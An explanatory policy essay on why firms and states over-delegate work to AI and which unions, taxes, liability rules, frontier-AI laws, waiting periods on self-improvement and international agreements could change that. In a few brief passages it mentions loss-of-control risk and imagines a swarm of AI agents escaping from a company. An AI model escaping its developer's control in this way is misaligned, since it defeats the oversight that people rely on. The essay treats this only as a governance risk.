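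Office work is harder to monitor than a crane, but a union can still negotiate rules for it. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood writers won a contract that covered the major studios and streaming services together. AI-generated text did not count as literary material under the contract, so studios couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also had to tell writers when material they provided was AI-generated. They couldn't require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The contract thus controlled who decided to delegate work to AI, while still allowing delegation that writers wanted.

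Such contracts cover only employers whose workers the union represents. West Coast ports have a different union and contract, and some of their terminals are already automated, so an importer can send part of its cargo there. Freelance translators have no common employer to strike against, and they may also face antitrust trouble if they agree on rates, because the law generally treats independent contractors as businesses.

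A union's aims also differ from those of employers. In the layoff model, owners do best at 35% automation, but workers' income falls with every task that firms automate. Even if workers' income counted for only a third of the total and profit for two-thirds, the best rate in the example would be zero. A strong union could therefore negotiate a contract that holds automation well below the level that suits employers. Customers, who would pay part of the cost, take no part in the negotiations in either case.

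## Which laws, taxes and standards change the incentive to delegate?

A law can bind employers that no union contract covers, and governments also answer to customers. But many of the measures governments consider for automation would not weaken the trap. A firm decides how much to automate based on what it gains from delegating one more task, so a measure weakens the trap only if it changes that gain. A measure that only redistributes income may help people a great deal without changing how much firms automate.

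Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare policies this way in their layoff model. In their seven-firm example, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximise the firms' joint profit. The difference, 0.30, is the over-automation wedge.

### What each policy does to the wedge

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, with or without a job. Suppose people spend enough of it to bring each firm an extra $5 million a year. Each firm gets that money however much it automates, so its incentive to automate doesn't change. Automating the next task still saves $35,000 and costs $2,500 in sales, and the firm still stops automating at 65%. If new firms can enter the market, the wedge may grow, because higher profits attract competitors and each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. Basic income would still raise living standards. Payments only to displaced workers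 would narrow the wedge, because they replace spending that automation removes.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. When its rivals are at 65%, a firm earns $2.25 million more a year at 65% than at 35%. A 20% tax cuts that advantage to $1.8 million, but the firm still does best at 65%.

Sharing profits with workers helps a little. Suppose every firm pays all of its profits to its workers, who spend half of the money in the sector. A lost sale then does more damage, because it also lowers profits, which reduces payouts and spending further. In the formula for the firm's best rate, the number of firms N becomes N − λε(N − 1), where ε is the share of profits paid out. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1, that is 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 4. Each firm behaves as if it bore a quarter of the $17,500 loss instead of a seventh, and stops at about 61%. The wedge falls only to 0.26. Firms would not choose to share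 profits on their own, because each dollar a firm pays out brings back about seven cents in sales.

If retraining helped displaced workers recover 65% of their lost pay instead of 30%, each automated task would cost the sector $8,750 in sales, and the wedge would halve. Firms would automate slightly more than before, but the amount of automation that is best for them jointly would also rise.

Only a Pigouvian tax, a per-unit charge equal to the harm each unit does to others, fully closes the gap between a firm's own incentive and the collective interest. Each task the firm automates costs its six rivals a total of $15,000 in sales, so the tax equals that amount, or 0.30 in the model's units. The tax reduces the firm's gain per task, before integration costs, to $17,500, and the firm stops automating at 35% of its tasks.

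| Policy | Rate each firm chooses | Best joint rate | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Profits tax | 65% | 35% | 0.30 |
| All profits shared with workers | 61% | 35% | 0.26 |
| Workers recover 65% of lost pay | 67.5% | 52.5% | 0.15 |
| Tax of $15,000 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on how the revenue is used. A firm with 1,000 positions would automate 350 of them and pay $5.25 million a year in tax. It gains only $2.25 million from all firms holding back, so it ends up $3 million worse off than in the race. If the government returns the revenue equally to all firms, each keeps the full $2.25 million, but the displaced workers get none of the revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find it more natural to spend the revenue on those workers, for example on retraining, which would also lower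 the tax needed in later years. Spending it on workers is fairer, but it gives firms a reason to lobby against a tax that solves their collective problem.

### Can a government tax automation?

In May 2025, Amodei suggested to Axios that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of what they earn each time someone uses a model. That October, the minority staff of a US Senate committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders, recommended a robot tax on large corporations, along with profit-sharing and a 32-hour week. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published their case for a tax per task in March 2026.

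A 3% charge on the use of AI models reduces the gain from automating the next task only slightly. If AI companies passed on the whole charge, a task that costs $15,000 to automate would cost $450 more, and firms in the example would automate about 64% of their tasks instead of 65%. A tax large enough to close the wedge would equal the full price of the AI.

Economists have long objected that nobody can define a robot. When Bill Gates backed a robot tax in 2017, the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers asked why the government should single out robots and not word processors or boarding-pass kiosks. Automation is even harder to define in office work. A translator who corrects a machine's draft has automated part of a task, and a new agency that never employed translators has no displaced workers to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing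 records that rivals never see. They add that the rate need not be exact. In the example, a tax that is 50% too low or too high still recovers three-quarters of the lost joint profit. A bad definition is a bigger risk than a bad rate, because firms can rearrange their work to fall outside the definition.

A more theoretical objection goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that under certain conditions a government should leave methods of production untaxed and redistribute through taxes on income and consumption. Costinot and Werning (2023) allowed for limits on what such taxes can do and still found that the best tax on robots would be only a few per cent. These results concern taxes meant to redistribute income, so they don't rule out a tax on harm that firms do to one another. But they mean that the case for a large tax depends on the size of that harm, which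 nobody has measured. For example, if workers spent 1% of their income in their own sector instead of 50%, the right tax would be $300 per task.

The tax would also fall on automation that people want. In the model, firms still automate the tasks that save the most, so little of value is lost, but a real tax would apply equally to software that catches dosage errors and software that causes them. If displaced workers moved on to better-paid jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy instead of a tax. In a separate model, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) found that the best robot tax declines over time, reaching zero once the workers who chose their occupations before robots arrived have retired.

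A tax of $5.25 million a year also gives a firm that much incentive to move its automated work abroad and keep selling at home. A government can respond by charging the tax where the customer is, as the European Union does for the carbon emitted in making some imports. But it is harder for an inspector to find out whether a foreign agency used AI to translate a manual than to find out how a foreign mill made its steel.

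The right tax is higher when AI is more productive, because it must also offset the incentive to win market share from rivals. In the earlier example, where AI produces 10% more per task than a person, the tax rises from $15,000 to about $22,500. As AI improved, a government would have to keep raising the tax while customers were enjoying lower prices.

Making people cheaper to employ has the same effect on a firm's choice as making machines more expensive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the American tax system took between 25.5% and 33.5% of income from labour, but only about 5% of income from software and equipment after a 2017 reform. In the model, a subsidy of $15,000 for each position filled by a person would close the wedge and reduce automation to 35%. A tax office can also count employees more easily than automated tasks. The subsidy would cost $9.75 million a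 year for each firm in the example. A profits tax could fund it, although that tax would not change the wedge on its own.

### Liability and insurance

Liability changes a firm's decision by making the firm pay for the harm it causes. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective.

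Rules of proof strongly affect the incentive to delegate. In the earlier example, Agency A automated its dosage translations because only one injured patient in three could prove that the translation was at fault. It would keep its translators if more than two in three could prove this. But the directive binds manufacturers and importers, and a translation is a service, so the directive would affect A only through the price of its software. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and free open-source software developed outside a business. Liability also does little about harm spread thinly across many parties. For example, no court would compensate a firm's six rivals for sales they lost because its former employees now spend less.

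Insurance can make a firm pay now for the risk of a lawsuit later. This affects delegation only if the premium depends on how much work the firm hands over and how well people check it. A flat premium, like the basic income in the model, changes only how rich the firm is. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts such wording for the industry, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A firm whose insurer uses the exclusion must bear the risk itself, buy separate cover or keep the work with people.

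The exclusion is optional, so companies can escape it by buying from an insurer that doesn't use it. Very large companies can also cover their own losses. A very small company, such as an agency that earns $250,000 a year, couldn't pay a $1.5 million settlement and would close instead. Governments solved this problem for cars by making insurance compulsory.

### Public buyers, human decisions and technical standards

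Large customers can make restraint profitable. Suppose hospitals buy 30 of the 100 contracts in the translation agencies' market at the old price of $10,000 each, and deal only with agencies that use human translators for all their work. If B automates alone, it wins four-fifths of the other 70 contracts, as before, and earns $280,000, less than the $300,000 it made with translators. If B does automate, A earns $264,000 with its translators and only $175,000 without them. Each agency now earns more by keeping its translators, whatever the other does. But if the hospitals require human translators only for their own contracts, B can keep a few for that work, automate the rest and earn $370,000, so the trap remains for the other 70 contracts.

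In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep trained people overseeing AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and to put matching terms into contracts. This uses the government's buying power, but it binds only the agencies and their suppliers. It doesn't cover national security systems or companies that sell nothing to the government, and agencies can grant waivers. A public buyer can also push against limits on AI, as the Pentagon did when it refused Anthropic's.

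A legislature can instead reserve particular decisions for people. Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has barred health insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. Insurers don't lose business to covered competitors by complying, because those competitors must comply too. The law doesn't cover employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law largely stops states from regulating their plans.

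Such a rule can also become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim when they rejected claims in bulk. An insurer under pressure to cut costs has a strong incentive to hire one doctor to approve what the software recommends, so an inspector would need to check how long the doctor takes and how often the doctor disagrees with it. Dasdan argues more broadly that European labour rules override competition only partly, at a cost, and less over time.

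Technical standards can supply the detail that a law leaves out. An engineering committee specifies how to test a system or what a human overseer must be able to see, and the law then treats that standard as the minimum. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way for high-risk uses such as hiring software. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply, and one that doesn't must prove compliance another way. The act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it exempts military systems and leaves most everyday uses, including ordinary translation, outside the high-risk category. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring by up to 16 months. Until a standard exists, even careful companies have to guess how much to spend on compliance, which lets careless ones spend very little.

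### What the laws for frontier developers require

A few laws apply to frontier developers themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

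California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to register. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the costs. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports required by the act, so rivals and voters may never see them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports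 that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the act.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it offers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which companies must obey whether or not they sign the code. Developers of the most powerful models who sign promise to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, to bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

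| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
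| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None on grounds of danger | The Commission can restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market |

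Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports the New York fines and a similar Illinois law that starts in 2027. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the top category, so it would hardly affect a decision about when to train the next model. The American laws mainly make it harder to hide risks or ignore a published framework. That could help rivals in an assurance game, who need reliable information about each other. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change, and SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

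Firms that only use AI fall almost entirely outside these laws. FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* says that the act won't regulate most New York businesses directly, although it may lead customers and suppliers to ask them how they manage AI risks. These laws would not affect the translation agencies' decision to automate. The EU's market rules also largely do not cover a frontier model that a developer keeps for its own use.

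### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection "are not enough". On 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation that would go further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describe them:

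| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, internal use or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders who check safety practices |
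| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait before a much more capable model may help build later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

The wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer would need 180 days to build its next model with existing tools, but its newest model lets researchers work twice as fast. Without a wait, they finish in 90 days. With a 60-day wait, they do a third of the work at the old speed and the rest at the new one, and finish in 120 days. With a 90-day wait, they finish in 135. The wait therefore reduces what a developer gains by handing research to its newest system, and gives people time to find out whether that system is trustworthy.

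Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, and in this example it would lose a week by doing so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to the pressure to keep up. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company is again doing a little alone while asking for a law that would require everyone to do more. Amodei says "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

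How well a waiting period works depends on how it defines a much more capable model. A developer could make ten small improvements and claim that none of them meets the definition. Outsiders also can't see which model a researcher is using, so enforcing the waiting period would depend on the embedded evaluators.

In September, Amodei had considered two ways to limit the industry's pace. One was to cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, and the other was to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. He also says that the thresholds and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train. This would change the incentive much more than SB 53 does, because a developer that neglected its safeguards would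 lose its next model as well as some money. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day, also calls for shared limits on capability, but according to Parekh it names no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with that law, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but one of the experts Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

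### Would the rules protect the public or the leaders?

David Sacks criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks had raised a different objection in September, which *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) sums up as a reminder that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

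Anthropic's 14-day wait proves that reminder correct. But the companies lack more than permission. A law could stop rivals from overtaking a company that slows down, which the company can't do on its own.

The point about fixed costs is stronger. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes half the revenue of a company with $20 million in sales, but only 2% at $500 million and 0.1% at $10 billion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies away from the frontier, according to an article in Lawfare. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. To address that danger, a law would have to cover these models, which would impose the costs Sacks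 describes.

Critics who favour regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation shapes companies' incentives and that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly. But he notes that Amodei asked to slow the race while his own company was winning it, and he objects to letting a leading company set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but doesn't want the solution left to Anthropic and OpenAI. An earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company filed to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American describes sceptics who saw the call as a business strategy.

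A company's motives are hard to prove, but the design of a rule shows whom it would help:

| Design | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| The same paperwork for every developer | Favours large companies |
| A tax per automated task or per use of a model | Roughly neutral, because the bill grows with the business |
| A licence before training | Favours companies that already have one, or that know the regulator |
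| A limit on how fast each company may improve | Keeps the leader in the lead |
| A fixed ceiling on capability | Lets followers catch up |
| Thresholds that only good safeguards unlock | Favours companies that can afford the best safety teams |
| Federal law that replaces state law and liability | Favours every company it covers, at the expense of people who might sue |

The effect of the waiting period depends on which model regulators compare a new one with. If they use the same developer's previous model, every company waits and the leader stays ahead. If they use the best model in the industry, only the leader waits.

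By this measure, Amodei's proposal is mixed. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits, and he opposes both provisions. But he prefers capability thresholds, which suit a company with a large safety staff. He also wants the government to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. That may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Legislators could accept Anthropic's evidence about the danger and still let people who own no shares in the company choose the thresholds.

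## What can be done when the rivals are states?

Suppose a government orders every translation agency in its country to keep human translators. Agencies A and B can go back to charging $10,000 a contract, because neither can undercut the other. But an agency abroad can still use AI and charge $7,000. If clients respond as they did to Agency B's price cut, the foreign agency takes most of the market, and the translators lose their work anyway. The government now faces the same problem Agency A's owner did, but no higher authority can make the foreign government pass the same law.

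Olson's remedy for large groups was compulsion, but a government has little power to compel other states. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that countries, like companies, are under pressure not to slow down alone. A country that does may lose an industry or fall behind an enemy militarily.

### Europe moves its deadlines

The EU's AI Act was due to impose its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, on 2 August 2026. Five weeks earlier, the Council of the EU approved a law that postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the Council's press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the EU, 2026), a minister from Cyprus, which held the presidency, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The Council traced the change to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European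 competitiveness and a call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution".

Companies also lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared only that month. Even a government with no foreign competitors might postpone duties that nobody knew how to meet, so the delay is only partial evidence of a trap.

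The same law also made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that create nude images of real people and gave companies less time to start marking AI-generated content. It kept the duties for frontier models, which became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand access to these models, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time.

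### Washington against the states

American states have a government above them, so Congress could end any competition between them by passing one national AI law. So far, the federal government has mostly tried to remove state rules, partly because of competition with other countries. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in December, describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that to win, AI companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation". The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

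The order also argues that 50 different sets of rules are hard on start-ups. A single strict national law would solve that problem too. Only the argument about adversaries requires the national law to be light, and it applies to any costly rule that does not bind foreign companies.

Congress has not passed such a law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block enforcement that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

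Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of the end of November, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement that federal rules already displace some of them, and EPIC, a privacy group, replies that the agency has no such power. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But Trahan now wants the federal law to set minimum requirements, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. The bill's prospects depend on the new Congress, which meets in January.

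Colorado has already retreated. In May, it replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The governor had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so federal pressure was not the only cause.

### When one market's rules spread

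Strict rules can also spread abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) called *The Brussels Effect*. A foreign company follows EU rules at home too if the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate European version would cost too much. Suppose following the rules costs a company $30 million a year worldwide, or $20 million in Europe alone. The company follows them everywhere if a separate version costs another $15 million, but sells an unregulated version elsewhere if it costs only $5 million. Other governments may also copy the rules, which is easier once their own companies follow them.

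Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread both through companies, especially large American ones that sell high-risk systems, and through other governments' laws. The evidence so far is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also places extra duties on "high-impact" uses, but similar laws can come from a common source without one copying the other. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, so companies can also respond to EU rules by keeping some products out of the European market.

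The Brussels effect should be strongest for frontier models, because a developer that trains one model for the whole world can't train it carefully only for Europe. It should be weaker for hiring software, which can easily give explanations to applicants in Paris but not to those in Dallas. Nobody has been able to test the prediction about hiring software, because the AI Act's duties for it haven't started. The Act exempts military systems, so the Brussels effect offers little help with those.

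### Faster weapons and human review

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how a state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The speed of software can draw two armies into this dilemma. Suppose one state defends an airbase against drones, and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve each shot. The enemy's drones change course once a minute, so the officer can keep up. Then the enemy lets software steer them, and they change course every five seconds. The officer is now approving shots at places the drones have already left, so the defender lets software fire its guns without approval. The enemy can't be sure the defender will use this software only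 to protect the base, so it has a reason to let software fire without approval in its own defences.

Both sides are then more likely to fight by mistake. Suppose each side's system mistakes a harmless event for an attack twice a year, and officers catch 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The two sides together would open fire by mistake about once in 25 years. Without the officers, they would do so four times a year, and each mistake would look like an attack to the other side.

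Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a crew would have only seconds to react. In Ukraine, jamming adds another pressure to delegate, since a drone that loses contact with its operator can finish its attack only if software guides it.

The clearest reports of AI-supported targeting in 2026 come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a Palantir system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target.

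One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

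These reports don't show that Iran's speed forced the United States to delegate. American commanders could also have wanted AI because it let them hit more targets with the same staff. As with companies, the delegation is much better documented than the reason for it.

### Agreements that must enforce themselves

Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties can survive when nobody can force countries to join or stay. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that it attracts many members only when it achieves little more than countries would have achieved without it. When cooperation could achieve a great deal, few countries sign, because members have to make large sacrifices and outsiders benefit without making any.

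The pact between firms in the layoff model has the same structure, and it was stable only up to three members. If countries had payoffs of that form, three would still be the limit however many countries there were:

| Number of countries | Share of the possible joint gain that a pact of three achieves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

Almost every country can use AI in its offices and factories, so a treaty to limit that use would be near the bottom of this table. A treaty on training frontier models could start near the top, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. But Barrett assumes that members keep their promises for as long as they belong to the treaty. If the two countries can cheat in secret, having few members isn't enough to make the treaty work.

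A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined, like the threshold in a pact between firms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in 1989. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and is still not in force because several have not ratified it. An AI treaty would probably have to name the United States and China too, since neither is likely to accept strict limits without the other. Either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it.

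Countries can also penalise outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol does by restricting trade in the chemicals it controls. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. In his simulations of 15 regions, no coalition that cut emissions much was stable without a penalty. A tariff of a few per cent attracted most regions when the carbon price was moderate, but many stayed out even at a 10% tariff when the price was $100 a ton. Members gain from the tariff, so outsiders have good reason to believe they will impose it.

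### Could chips be the penalty?

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the tariff is cutting off access to advanced chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and a country needs many to train frontier models. Suppose staying outside a pact is worth $40 billion a year to a state, and losing imported chips would cost it $60 billion a year. It then does best by joining. But if its own factories become able to replace half of those imports, the penalty falls to $30 billion and it does best by leaving. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, withholding chips also loses money for the countries that sell them, so the threat is less believable.

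The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but China can't end the restrictions by agreeing to slow down. They may slow its progress, but they give it no reason to choose restraint. To work as a club's penalty, the restrictions would have to loosen for a country that accepted verified limits. Washington kept them out of its September talks with Beijing, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei also wants to seek international coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". That may preserve America's lead, but it rules out looser restrictions, the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for restraint.

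Supplying China with chips is risky because China could keep them even if it left the pact. Renting it computing power in foreign data centres would be safer because the owners could cut off access, though China might not want to depend on those owners. Members could also share medical advances or safety methods, but findings that anyone can read give outsiders no reason to join.

### What exists, and what anyone can check

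States have agreed on very little so far, and outsiders can check even less:

| Measure | What states have agreed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | People should control the decision to use them | Almost nothing, because launch procedures are secret |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | To create a channel for AI incidents and hold talks | Whether messages get an answer, but not whether a state hides an incident |
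| UN talks on autonomous weapons | To keep talking | Sometimes what a captured weapon could do, but rarely whether a person approved a shot |
| Draft treaties on advanced AI | Nothing yet | Large data centres and chip sales, but not small training runs or better methods |

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because a machine that started a nuclear war by mistake would be a disaster for its owner too. It does not cover the software that detects an attack and advises the person who decides.

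The incident channel came out of a meeting in New York on 20 September 2026 between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the channel was to cover AI incidents that threaten national security, and that accusations of AI theft were straining relations. Days later, both governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and China calls it AI.

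On 12 November, the two sides were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, 2026). A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call.

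The channel could prevent an accidental war, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. For example, one government could warn the other that a swarm of AI agents had escaped from a company and was not a state attack. A government has its own reason to send that warning, so the channel could work even if the two countries don't trust each other much.

Governments have held formal expert talks on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2017. The talks run by consensus, so any participating state can block a treaty. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia voting against, but the resolution is not binding. A ban on firing without human approval would be especially hard to verify, because a software update can remove the approval step without changing how the weapon looks.

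Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. Running 100,000 advanced chips takes about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use, and the chips need buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of even fairly small groups of chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check whether the training run the developer describes would produce the same record.

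A limit on computing operations becomes less reliable as methods improve. If developers each year need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same result, after two years a run at the limit achieves what once took nine times as much. States would have to keep lowering the treaty's limit, and each reduction would bring more data centres, including smaller ones, under inspection.

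### Whom to deal with first

The draft treaty starts with the United States and China because a limit on frontier training would achieve little without both. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They argue for a more modest start, in which the two governments get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular talks could be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

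Amodei lists coordination among democracies before a global agreement, though he says the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Democracies are also more likely to let one another's inspectors in, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But slowing down shrinks the lead. If democracies were 12 months ahead and slowed by a third while China kept its pace, China would catch up in three years. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a trailing state may race harder when the leader pauses. A pact among democracies could therefore give them more time, but it couldn't last indefinitely without China.

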